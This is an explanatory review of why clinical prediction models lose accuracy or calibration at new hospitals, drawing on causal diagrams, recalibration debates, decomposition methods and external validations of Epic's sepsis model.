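Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, had already explained the point about calibration with two simple models for detecting Alzheimer's disease. One uses APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. If the variant is rarer in a new population, that is no reason to think carriers' risk has changed, so it is reasonable to use the same model there. The other uses the concentration of tau protein in the spinal fluid, which the disease raises. If fewer people in the new population have high tau, the disease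 is probably rarer there, and a person with high tau is then less likely to have it.

Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues examined this in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* (2023), using a simulation based on 1,737 participants in a North American study of Alzheimer's disease. They drew a causal diagram, estimated the strength of each arrow from the data, and generated artificial populations of 10,000 people. In one, they lowered the mean age from about 73 to 35. The average gap between predicted and observed risk grew by 0.9 percentage points for a logistic regression that used only direct causes of cognitive impairment, and by 30 points for one that used only consequences, such as brain volumes and the score on a short cognitive test. AUROC changed by only a few hundredths, and in no consistent direction.

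The 30-point loss needs a different explanation from the disease test example, because the share of people with cognitive impairment fell only from 70.0% to 68.3%. Age affected other variables as well as the outcome, and van Amsterdam describes the set-up as a mixture of the diagnostic case and the yellow fingers case. The average cognitive test score rose from 27.3 to 29.6 out of 30, so the model presumably underestimated the risk for many impaired people. When Fehr and colleagues made APOE ε4 rarer instead, the share with impairment fell to 63.1%, but using causes was only 0.8 points better.

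In the simulation's fitted equations, impairment became slightly less likely with age, the reverse of what doctors observe. Fehr and colleagues suspect this happened because the study enrolled only older people, so the results for a population with a mean age of 35 rest on a doubtful extrapolation.

Van Amsterdam suggests that developers choose inputs according to which measure matters most. Emergency department triage depends mainly on ranking patients correctly, which favours using only effects, while managing cardiovascular risk depends on accurate probabilities, which favours using only causes. But leaving out useful inputs can reduce accuracy. In the simulation, models that used every variable had a higher AUROC than models that used only causes, in the original population and every altered one. The calibration gap of the logistic regression with every variable grew by only 3.1 points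 in the much younger population.

### When neither measure changes

Van Amsterdam argues that having the same AUROC and calibration at several sites is weaker evidence for a model than developers usually think, because a real difference in case-mix should have changed one of them. If neither changed, the sites may have had similar patients, and the results would then be a poor guide to how the model would do elsewhere. The evidence is stronger for a diagnostic model that keeps its AUROC while its calibration shifts.

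This is a useful warning, but van Amsterdam goes too far in writing that stability in both measures proves the sites were not meaningfully different. Very different mixes of patients can produce the same AUROC, as van Amsterdam acknowledges in a footnote to the same paper. In the death model example, the model has exactly the same AUROC at a hospital where 47.5% of patients are older as at the vendor, where 20% are, and it is perfectly calibrated at both. Comparing the patients' ages is a simpler and more reliable way to check whether the sites were alike.

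### A test on cardiovascular models

Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular prediction models, taken from a published review. For each validation, van Amsterdam divided the change in AUROC by the original model's margin over 0.5, the value for random guessing. A fall from 0.80 to 0.74 is therefore a loss of 20%. If the theory is right, this relative change should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones.

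The variance of the change was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), so a typical change was nearly three times as large. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, with 16 validations between them, and the interval treats every validation as independent even though many tested the same model.

The comparison also does not account for how much the sites differed. If researchers validated the diagnostic models at hospitals much like the original ones, AUROC would have stayed stable even if the theory were wrong. Calibration figures would have helped to rule this out, because a diagnostic model's calibration should change when the case-mix does. The review had no calibration figures, so that prediction remains untested on these models.

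### Why sensitivity varies with prevalence

In the theory, a patient either has a disease or doesn't, but many diseases vary in severity. Suppose the disease test detects 80% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. Half of the source's cases are severe, which gives the sensitivity of 60%. If only a quarter of the target's cases are severe, sensitivity there is 50%, and the positive predictive value is 17% instead of 20%. The patients without the disease may differ too. If fewer of them have conditions that resemble it, specificity might be 97%, and the positive predictive value would then be 25%.

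A test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the mix of patients, which doctors call the *spectrum effect*. Hospitals where a disease is common often see more advanced cases, and more patients with other conditions that resemble it. In published evaluations of diagnostic tests, sensitivity tends to rise with prevalence and specificity tends to fall.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) cites an analysis of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. That matters little if two hospitals' prevalences differ by 5 points, but a 30-point difference could change specificity by 3 to 15 points.

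The article's example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease shows how much a test's accuracy can vary between groups of patients. Among people with systolic blood pressure above 140, a positive result was 3.8 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it. Among people with lower blood pressure, it was 17 times as common. If 20% of each group had the disease, a positive result would mean a 49% chance of disease for someone with high blood pressure and an 81% chance for someone with lower blood pressure. A hospital that corrected only for prevalence would miss this difference.

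### Causes that the model doesn't record

Prognostic models face a related problem, because no model records every cause of the outcome. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, illustrate it with the same gene variant that Piccininni and colleagues used. They apply an older account of causation, the *sufficient-component-cause* model, in which an outcome occurs when a complete set of causes comes together. In their simplest version, people develop Alzheimer's disease if they have some required cause U and also have either the gene variant T or an alternative cause V:

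D = (T or V) and U

Nobody has recorded U or V. In the source, 25% of people carry the variant, 30% have U and 15% have V, all independently. The disease therefore develops in 30% of carriers and in 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% of other people, or 10.9% overall. All three causes are more common in the target, where 30% of people carry the variant, 40% have U and 20% have V, and 17.6% of people develop the disease.

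A researcher who knows only the target's overall figure of 17.6% could keep the source's risks as they are or adjust them for prevalence with Bayes' rule. Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose another method, which multiplies the odds of all three causes by the same factor, here 1.44, so that the overall figure matches.

| Method | Risk for carriers | Risk for non-carriers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the source's risks | 30.0% | 4.5% |
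| Adjust for prevalence | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| Shift all causes equally | 38.2% | 7.7% |
| True risk in the target | 40.0% | 8.0% |

Both adjustments are far better than none, and the new method does best. But the example favors it, because the true odds of the three causes rose by fairly similar factors, between 1.29 and 1.56. If the target had instead reached 17.6% only because 51% of its people carried the variant, carriers' risk would still be 30%, and the adjustments would wrongly raise it to 43% or 38%. The overall figure is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which method is right.

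Adjusting for prevalence means assuming that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found no simple pattern of variation in a disease's causes that would make this true for a prognostic marker. They simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several patterns, and no method was best under every pattern. When the three causes tended to rise and fall together, adjusting for prevalence did better than keeping the source population's risks, and shifting all causes equally did better still. They think this pattern is common because poverty, for example, can make several causes of heart disease more frequent at once.

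A difference in U or V corresponds to an S node pointing at the outcome, which van Amsterdam's prognosis diagram leaves out. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption that there is no such difference is often doubtful. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, a British score for cardiovascular risk with up to 22 predictors. Using it unchanged in another country assumes that the causes it doesn't include, such as environmental exposures and the quality of preventive care, are the same there.

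### The dispute over recalibration

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warned in *Calibration* that developers pay too little attention to calibration and that badly calibrated models can mislead doctors and harm patients. They advised considering an update whenever a model is poorly calibrated in a new setting. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) oppose adjusting a model mathematically without asking why its predictions are off, and they quote this advice as an example.

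In Swaminathan and colleagues' main example, Hospital A develops a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently, so Hospital B recalibrates it. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's approach to pathology, the original model will soon be better, even for Hospital B's patients. They also expect harm if Hospital B's approach is unusual, but the recalibrated model still suits Hospital B in that case, and the harm arises only if other hospitals adopt that model.

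Changing the intercept doesn't always solve the problem either. Swaminathan and colleagues describe two dementia models that underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones even after researchers refitted the intercept. The researchers traced the problem to age. The models were developed using data from younger people, and the association of dementia with body mass index and cholesterol varies with age.

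Swaminathan and colleagues also object to correcting models site by site. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so studying a sepsis model separately at each one would be impractical. Knowing the cause of a miscalibration can help even hospitals that have collected no data. In one prostate cancer study, for example, family history was a stronger predictor in clinical records than in research data. The likely reason is that doctors tended to write down only the more serious cases among relatives, which probably happens at other hospitals too.

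The two sides disagree less than the word "reflexive" suggests. Van Calster and colleagues recommended considering an update, not making one automatically. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration after someone has looked for the cause, and they concede that hospitals may lack the data and expertise for a full investigation.

Van Amsterdam's theory can help a hospital know what to expect before it investigates. Miscalibration is normal when a diagnostic model moves to a place where the disease is rarer, and van Amsterdam thinks that models using effects as inputs will probably always need recalibrating in a new setting. If a prognostic model built on causes was well calibrated in the source setting but isn't in the target, a different mix of those causes can't explain the change. The hospital should then look for differences in treatment, in how staff record data, or in causes the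 model leaves out. A lower AUROC alone is not a good reason to refit such a model.

Small hospitals may have too few patients to recalibrate reliably. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a model that predicts readmission or death within 30 days of discharge, at a large academic hospital in Tennessee and two smaller hospitals in its network. Under statistical guidelines, one of the smaller hospitals needed 16,461 patients but had only 3,187, and the other needed 15,299 but had only 905. Recalibrating on these patients brought the predictions closer to the observed frequencies but made the results more variable. Pooling patients from all three hospitals made little difference, because between 88% and 97% of them came from the large one.

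Brown and colleagues' method of recalibration estimates both an intercept and a slope. Adjusting for prevalence requires only the overall frequency of the outcome. If 10% of 905 patients are readmitted, the margin of error on that 10% is about 2 percentage points. A hospital with that many patients could therefore make the adjustment, but it would need other evidence that this was the right correction.

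## How differences between hospitals enter the data

To correct an imported model, a hospital has to know how its records differ from the vendor's. Adjusting for prevalence, for example, is right for only some differences. A selection diagram helps because it shows the steps between a patient's disease and the record entries a model uses, and any of these steps may differ between hospitals.

### A diagram of the hospital record

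The table describes a simple version of the diagram.

| Variable | Arrows into it from | What a selection node would represent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease | Risk factors | An older population, or more smokers |
| Severity | Disease | Patients who come later or only after referral |
| Admission | Disease, severity | Rules on whom to admit or enrol |
| Tests ordered | Severity | Habits about what to measure and when |
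| Test results | Disease, severity, tests ordered | Different scanners, monitors or laboratory methods |
| Treatment | Severity, test results | Different protocols and staffing |
| Outcome | Severity, treatment | Causes nobody records, such as care at home |
| Coding | Test results, treatment | Different coding rules and financial incentives |
| Recorded outcome | Outcome, coding | Different definitions or length of follow-up |

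A hospital that draws all nine selection nodes can't use the source data, so it has to justify removing some. For example, if two hospitals share a laboratory and the model uses only blood tests, they may not need the node at test results.

The record contains only admitted patients, so any analysis of it conditions on admission. Admission is a common effect of different diseases, as in the example of pneumonia and broken hips. Two hospitals that serve identical towns can therefore find different associations between diseases among their patients if one admits milder cases than the other.

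The model's inputs are test results, codes and similar entries, not disease and severity themselves. These entries depend on both the patient and the hospital. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) points out that holding them fixed doesn't block the hospital's influence on the prediction. In the diagram, arrows from severity and from a selection node collide at the test result. Once we know the result, learning which hospital produced it therefore gives us more information about how ill the patient is.

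*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there are different. Suppose half of all patients have a blood pressure of 85 and a 30% risk of death, and the other half have a blood pressure of 95 and a 10% risk. If the second hospital's monitors read 10 points too high, a reading of 95 means a 10% risk at the first hospital but a 30% risk at the second. Reweighting the first hospital's patients can't fix this, because all of its patients with a reading of 95 have a 10% risk. Subtracting 10 from every reading at the second hospital fixes the problem completely.

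### Mistakes in development and differences in care

Lasko and colleagues divide the reasons for failure into experimental sources, which researchers control, and inherent sources, which come from the way care produces data. They list four experimental sources:

- *Overfitting*: the model relies on patterns that occur in its training data by chance.
- *Information leaks*: the training data contain information that won't be available when doctors use the model. Suppose researchers use the records of sepsis patients only up to the onset of sepsis, but everyone else's up to discharge. Coming off a ventilator, which happens late in a stay, then seems to predict that a patient won't get sepsis.
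- *Mismatched definitions*: the same name refers to different things in the two datasets.
- *The wrong question*: users want to know something the model wasn't trained to predict.

A 1997 model addressed the wrong question by predicting whether pneumonia patients would survive with ordinary hospital care. Its developers wanted to know who could safely go home, and assumed that low-risk patients would survive about as often there. But patients with asthma survived unusually often because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model estimated P(y | x), but the decision required P(y | do(x)).

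The inherent sources are differences in how common the causes of disease are and in how each hospital observes, treats and records patients. Lasko and colleagues suspect that these cause many failures but know of no experiment that has measured how much each kind contributes.

The two kinds are hardest to tell apart for definitions. A researcher can apply one definition of sepsis to two datasets only if both contain the necessary measurements. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. No definition applied later can fully recover those cases.

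### Images that reveal the hospital

In a well-known early study of medical imaging, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources that differed in both equipment and frequency of disease. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network in Indiana.

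A neural network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The combined figure was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data, since the network's AUROC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. AUROC measures how often a patient with pneumonia is ranked above one without it. In nearly three quarters of such pairs in the combined test, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so any clue to the hospital helped the network rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861.

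Another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. In the combined training data, the hospital was a common cause of both an image's appearance and pneumonia, much as smoking is a common cause of both yellow fingers and lung cancer.

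Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of each group had pneumonia, but the rates at the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC on both combined | AUROC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
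| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The further apart the two rates were, the better the network did on the combined test and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. But we would expect this pattern if the network relied on clues about which hospital an image came from. These networks were small by today's standards, though a more capable one would presumably detect the same clues at least as easily.

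The hospitals also differed in their patients and labels. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. At Mount Sinai, an image was labeled as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The diagram therefore needs selection nodes at severity, admission, test results and the recorded outcome, and the study can't show how much each difference contributed.

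### When and how often staff take measurements

Doctors order more tests when they are worried about a patient, so the timing of measurements can help predict death even when the values are normal. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) examined whether this information carries over to new settings. Pike trained models on the first 48 hours of records from 7,762 intensive care patients at one hospital. The simplest model used mainly the latest value of each measurement. A second added trajectories, such as whether blood pressure was rising or falling, and a third added observation patterns, meaning when and how often staff took measurements.

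The table shows how each addition changed log loss, a measure of error that penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Test patients | Adding trajectories | Adding observation patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21,682 later patients at the same hospital (MIMIC-IV) | −0.0136 | −0.0056 |
| 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals (eICU) | −0.0145 | +0.0011 |

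Trajectories helped as much at other hospitals as at the original one. Observation patterns reduced the error by about 2% at the original hospital but had no clear benefit at the others (95% interval −0.0009 to 0.0036). Trajectories helped in 76% of all the eICU hospitals and 91% of the 79 larger ones, while observation patterns helped in 48% and 57%. When hospitals have few deaths, chance pushes these shares towards 50%, so the 48% doesn't mean that observation patterns do harm at half of all hospitals.

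Observation patterns can carry over if the model learns them from many hospitals. When Pike trained a model on eICU instead, observation patterns improved predictions at eICU hospitals left out of training and at the original hospital. The improvement at the original hospital held even with only 7,762 training patients. Pike suggests that variety in measuring habits matters more than the number of patients, but acknowledges that the two databases differ in other ways too.

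### Two scores for the same patient

A model's inputs may also reflect how the hospital treats patients. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, a longer stay predicted more readmissions at two hospitals and fewer at a third, although all three belonged to one health system. The researchers suggest that some patients with milder symptoms at the third hospital left quickly and then relapsed, so discharge habits may be part of the reason.

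*Learning a Continuous Sepsis Severity Score Without Hour-by-Hour Supervision* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares models from two institutions on the same patients. The researchers used records of 29,116 sepsis patients in Massachusetts and 7,691 in Georgia. Their models turn 43 routine measurements into an hourly severity score. Nobody knows a patient's true severity at each hour, so the researchers trained the models on pairs of stays, one from a patient who survived and one from a patient who died, to give the survivor a lower total score.

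They then used both institutions' models to score patients left out of training, and correlated each patient's two scores across hours. The median correlation was 0.54 for the Massachusetts patients and 0.59 for the Georgia patients. Scores from groups of models trained at the same institution correlated much more strongly, at 0.92 and 0.90. For 14.2% of the Massachusetts patients and 12.7% of the Georgia patients, the correlation was negative, so one score tended to rise as the other fell.

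Each institution's models predicted death reasonably well among its own patients, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.77. Two scores can therefore pass the usual test of discrimination at their own institutions, yet one can show a patient improving while the other shows the same patient getting worse.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that differences in treatment are part of the reason. The inputs don't include dialysis, ventilation or drugs that raise blood pressure, so the models can't distinguish an untreated patient from one whose results are similar because of treatment. The score hardly responded to rising creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, in patients whose kidneys were already worst, perhaps because many of them were receiving kidney support. But the two groups also differed in other ways. In Georgia 23.7% died or went to a hospice, compared with 15.1% in Massachusetts. So the study doesn't establish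 that the selection node belongs at treatment.

### Recruitment and trial conditions

Clinical trials should be an easier case than hospital records because they follow written protocols. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data on 1,513 patients from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Its models used 217 characteristics recorded at the start to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and random guessing gives 0.50.

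| Patients used for testing | Average balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 |
| Patients held out from the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients in another trial | 0.54 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 |

Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor transfer. The patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may not have recorded the right characteristics, or outcomes may depend on details of recruitment and treatment. Such details are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial can't learn their effect, and a model trained on four combined trials has only four examples to learn from.

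The biggest fall, from 0.72 to 0.60, happened within trials and reflects overfitting, which no selection node can explain. Differences between trials are needed only to explain the remaining fall of 0.06, and overfitting may account for some of that too. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* reports that predictions generalised after training on only 384 patients with 33 informative characteristics. After the researchers added many uninformative characteristics, predictions failed to generalise even with 1,414 patients.

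Another study had more success with two quite different groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. According to *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, models trained on either group predicted who in the other would be in remission after three months, instead of four weeks, with a balanced accuracy of about 64% to 66%. This accuracy is modest, but it suggests that Chekroud and colleagues' results don't apply to every model of this kind.

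### Separating site practice from disease

One response to local differences is to train models that avoid unstable inputs. Lasko and colleagues doubt that this will work well for hospital records, because local practice affects nearly every entry, and removing all the affected entries could leave little to predict from. They propose training two models instead. A *process model*, trained separately for each hospital, estimates the patient's underlying condition from that hospital's tests, images and codes. A *disease model*, shared by all hospitals, then predicts the diagnosis or outcome from the estimated condition.

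One example is a system that reads retinal scans and recommends whether to refer the patient to a specialist. It got 5.5% of referrals wrong on the type of scanner it was developed for, and 46% wrong on another type. The system first outlines the layers of tissue, then makes a recommendation from the outlines. After its developers retrained only the outlining stage on images from the new scanner, the error rate there fell to 3%.

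This worked because the developers knew that the tissue layers were what mattered, and experts could outline them by hand as training examples. Nobody can outline the severity of sepsis in the same way. If the process model's estimates are poor, information about the hospital also leaks into the disease model. Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their proposal.

The proposal also suits diagnosis better than prognosis. Once we know the state of a patient's retina, we learn little more about whether the patient has an eye disease from knowing the hospital. But a patient's chance of surviving sepsis depends on treatment as well as on the disease, so the disease model would also need information about the treatment the patient will get.

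### Dividing a fall in accuracy

When a model does worse at a new hospital, researchers often suggest a reason without testing it. In *Transportability of bacterial infection prediction models for critically ill patients*, Eickelberg, Sanchez-Pinto and colleagues report that a model's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.74 in community intensive care units, and they think a different case mix is the likely cause. Researchers who have outcomes from both settings can estimate how much of a fall comes from a changed mix of inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcome.

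Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, provide a method for this. Suppose the hospital has now followed its 1,000 patients for a year and found that half of the older ones died, not 30%. The average error (Brier score) of the vendor's original model is then 0.141 higher at the hospital than in the source. The method divides this rise as follows:

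1. Calculate the average error at each site, here 0.082 and 0.223.
2. Pool the patients and train a classifier to estimate, from the inputs alone, the probability that a patient comes from the target. This is 400/1,200 = 1/3 for younger patients and 600/800 = 3/4 for older ones.
3. Weight each source patient by this probability, and each target patient by one minus it. Both groups then have the same mix, 64% younger and 36% older. (If the samples differ in size, the weights need a correction.)
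4. Recalculate both average errors with these weights. They are 0.110 for the source and 0.153 for the target.
5. Subtract each of the four averages from the next.

| Patient mix | Death rates and errors | Average error | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Source | 0.082 | |
| Shared | Source | 0.110 | 0.028 |
| Shared | Target | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| Target | Target | 0.223 | 0.070 |

The middle increase, 0.043, comes from the changed relation, because the patient mix stays the same during that step. The other two increases come from the changed mix and total 0.098. The shared mix gives most weight to types of patient that are common at both sites, because we can compare the two relations only for those types. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of type x in the source and the target, that type's share in the shared mix is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

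Each increase suggests a different remedy. If the first is large, the target has more of the patients the model already found difficult, and retraining on reweighted source data may help. If the last is large, the model does badly on patient types that were rare in the source, so developers need more data on them. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the first and last increases is somewhat arbitrary. If the middle increase is large, developers may need to collect new outcome data from the target or add an input they left out.

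In one example from Cai and colleagues, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted who was employed. It was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the fall to a changed relation between the model's inputs and employment. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education, which is higher in Maryland and affects employment. A new model that included education, still trained only on West Virginia, was right for 70% of people in Maryland. The relation can therefore change between two places because their populations differ in something nobody recorded.

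### Other ways to divide the same fall

Methods can divide the same fall differently. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from a standard division that changes the mix first and then the relation. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, average over every order in which the changes could happen, a technique from game theory known as the Shapley value. For the hospital in the example, the results are:

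| Method | Due to the mix | Due to the relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cai and colleagues | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Mix first, then relation | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Average over both orders | 0.093 | 0.048 |

The higher death rate raises the average error for older patients by 0.12, and its total effect depends on the share of patients who are older. The first method uses the shared mix, with 36% older patients, and the second uses the hospital's own mix, with 60%. The third uses 40%, the average of the source's 20% and the hospital's 60%. All three are correct, but they measure slightly different things. A hospital that wants to know how much lower its error would be if its patients had the source's death rates should use the second method, which gives 0.072.

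Zhang and colleagues' method can also divide a fall in performance among individual mechanisms, if its users supply a causal diagram and have data on every variable in it. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on patients in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients in the South. The Brier score, where higher is worse, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise to age. The researchers had created a difference in age by removing some older patients from the Midwestern data, so this was partly a check on the method. After they added more older patients and retrained the model, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

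The diagram matters because the same data can support different explanations of a fall in a model's performance. If a disease causes its symptoms and becomes more common, the change in prevalence accounts for the whole fall. An analysis that treats the symptoms as causes will find that both the mix of symptoms and their relation to the disease have changed. With Cai and colleagues' method, researchers can partly check this by using the outcome in place of the inputs and seeing how much of the fall a change in prevalence explains.

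SHIFT, a method by Singh and colleagues, uses hypothesis tests and so doesn't need a detailed diagram. It also looks for differences that may not show up in an average. A readmission model might be right for 85% of patients at one hospital and 83% at another, yet be far less accurate for one group at the second. SHIFT first tests whether any sufficiently large group has lost more accuracy than the user will tolerate, either because the mix of patients differs or because the relation between their characteristics and the outcome does. If so, it tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the loss. It flags every explanation that the data don't rule out, so a small sample may leave a long list for an expert to check.

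Researchers have also used these ideas outside medicine. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies Cai and colleagues' method to consumer panels simulated by language models. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) estimates the size of each kind of change directly and corrects a standard estimator that exaggerates how much two sets of inputs differ.

### The data this requires

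To split a fall in accuracy among its causes, researchers need individual patients' inputs and outcomes from both hospitals, recorded with the same definitions. Training the classifier also requires pooling both hospitals' inputs. A vendor that publishes only an AUROC does not provide enough information for this.

Smaller changes take more patients to detect. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, detecting a rise in older patients' death rate from 30% to 50% takes about 93 older patients from each hospital. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes nearly 1,400 from each. Dividing the fall reliably may take more patients, because the weights make some patients count for much more than others.

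Even a precise division doesn't show where the selection node belongs. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists standards of care and unrecorded risk factors among the causes of a changed relation, and the miscalibrated monitors in the blood pressure example would also change the relation. Butler and colleagues stress that such causes can look the same in the data but need different remedies.

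To tell them apart, the hospital needs to know how its records were produced, including which devices staff used, when they took measurements, what treatment patients received and when coding rules changed. Researchers may not know which of these details matter until they look. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues did not discover that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers until they reviewed images by hand.

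## The Epic sepsis model across US hospitals

Epic's sepsis model is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care, and researchers have tested it at dozens of American hospitals. Every 15 to 20 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff receive an alert.

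### Version 1: reported and measured accuracy

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression built on records from three health care organisations, and Epic's documentation reports an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent tests covering 922,754 hospital stays and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70).

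That interval is for the average AUROC across hospitals. Judging by the spread of all 11 pooled results, the AUROC at a single new hospital could lie anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.79. Nine of the results come from one study, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), in which hospitals' AUROCs ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The other two come from the University of Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so the total probably counts some hospital stays twice.

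The better known of the Michigan studies, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

An earlier study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), reported much better results from 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. One author was an Epic employee. The AUROC was 0.73, and 44% of flagged patients had sepsis. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, which put its frequency at 18%, against 7% under Michigan's clinical definition. With the same sensitivity and specificity as in Colorado, about 20% of flagged patients would have sepsis if its frequency were 7%. Most of the gap between Colorado's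 44% and Michigan's 12% therefore comes from how common sepsis was, which depends on how each study defined it as well as on the patients.

### Why the first version disappointed

Epic had also used billing codes to develop the model. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing habits vary between hospitals and that Epic set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, but he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

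The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the doctor is then alerted to something they already suspect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan by changing which predictions counted in the evaluation.

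| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Epic's reported range lies between the values in the first two rows, so one hospital could have obtained a figure above that range or far below it from the same model and patients. A gap between a vendor's AUROC and a hospital's is evidence of a transport failure only if both counted the same predictions.

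The last row doesn't prove that antibiotics caused the drop in AUROC, because early predictions are harder for any model, which has less information to use. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell between the second and third rows, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so only the remaining 0.06 suggests that Epic's model relied on what doctors had already done.

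Alerts also came late at other hospitals. In Colorado, the score typically reached the threshold seven hours after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in the emergency departments there, which may explain part of the delay. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied two Houston emergency departments where the model did run. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun.

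The third possible cause is the small number of development sites. Three organisations provide few examples of how hospitals differ, and Ostermayer and colleagues think their mostly Hispanic and Black patients were unlike those Epic had used to develop the model. Nobody has tested whether more sites would have helped this model.

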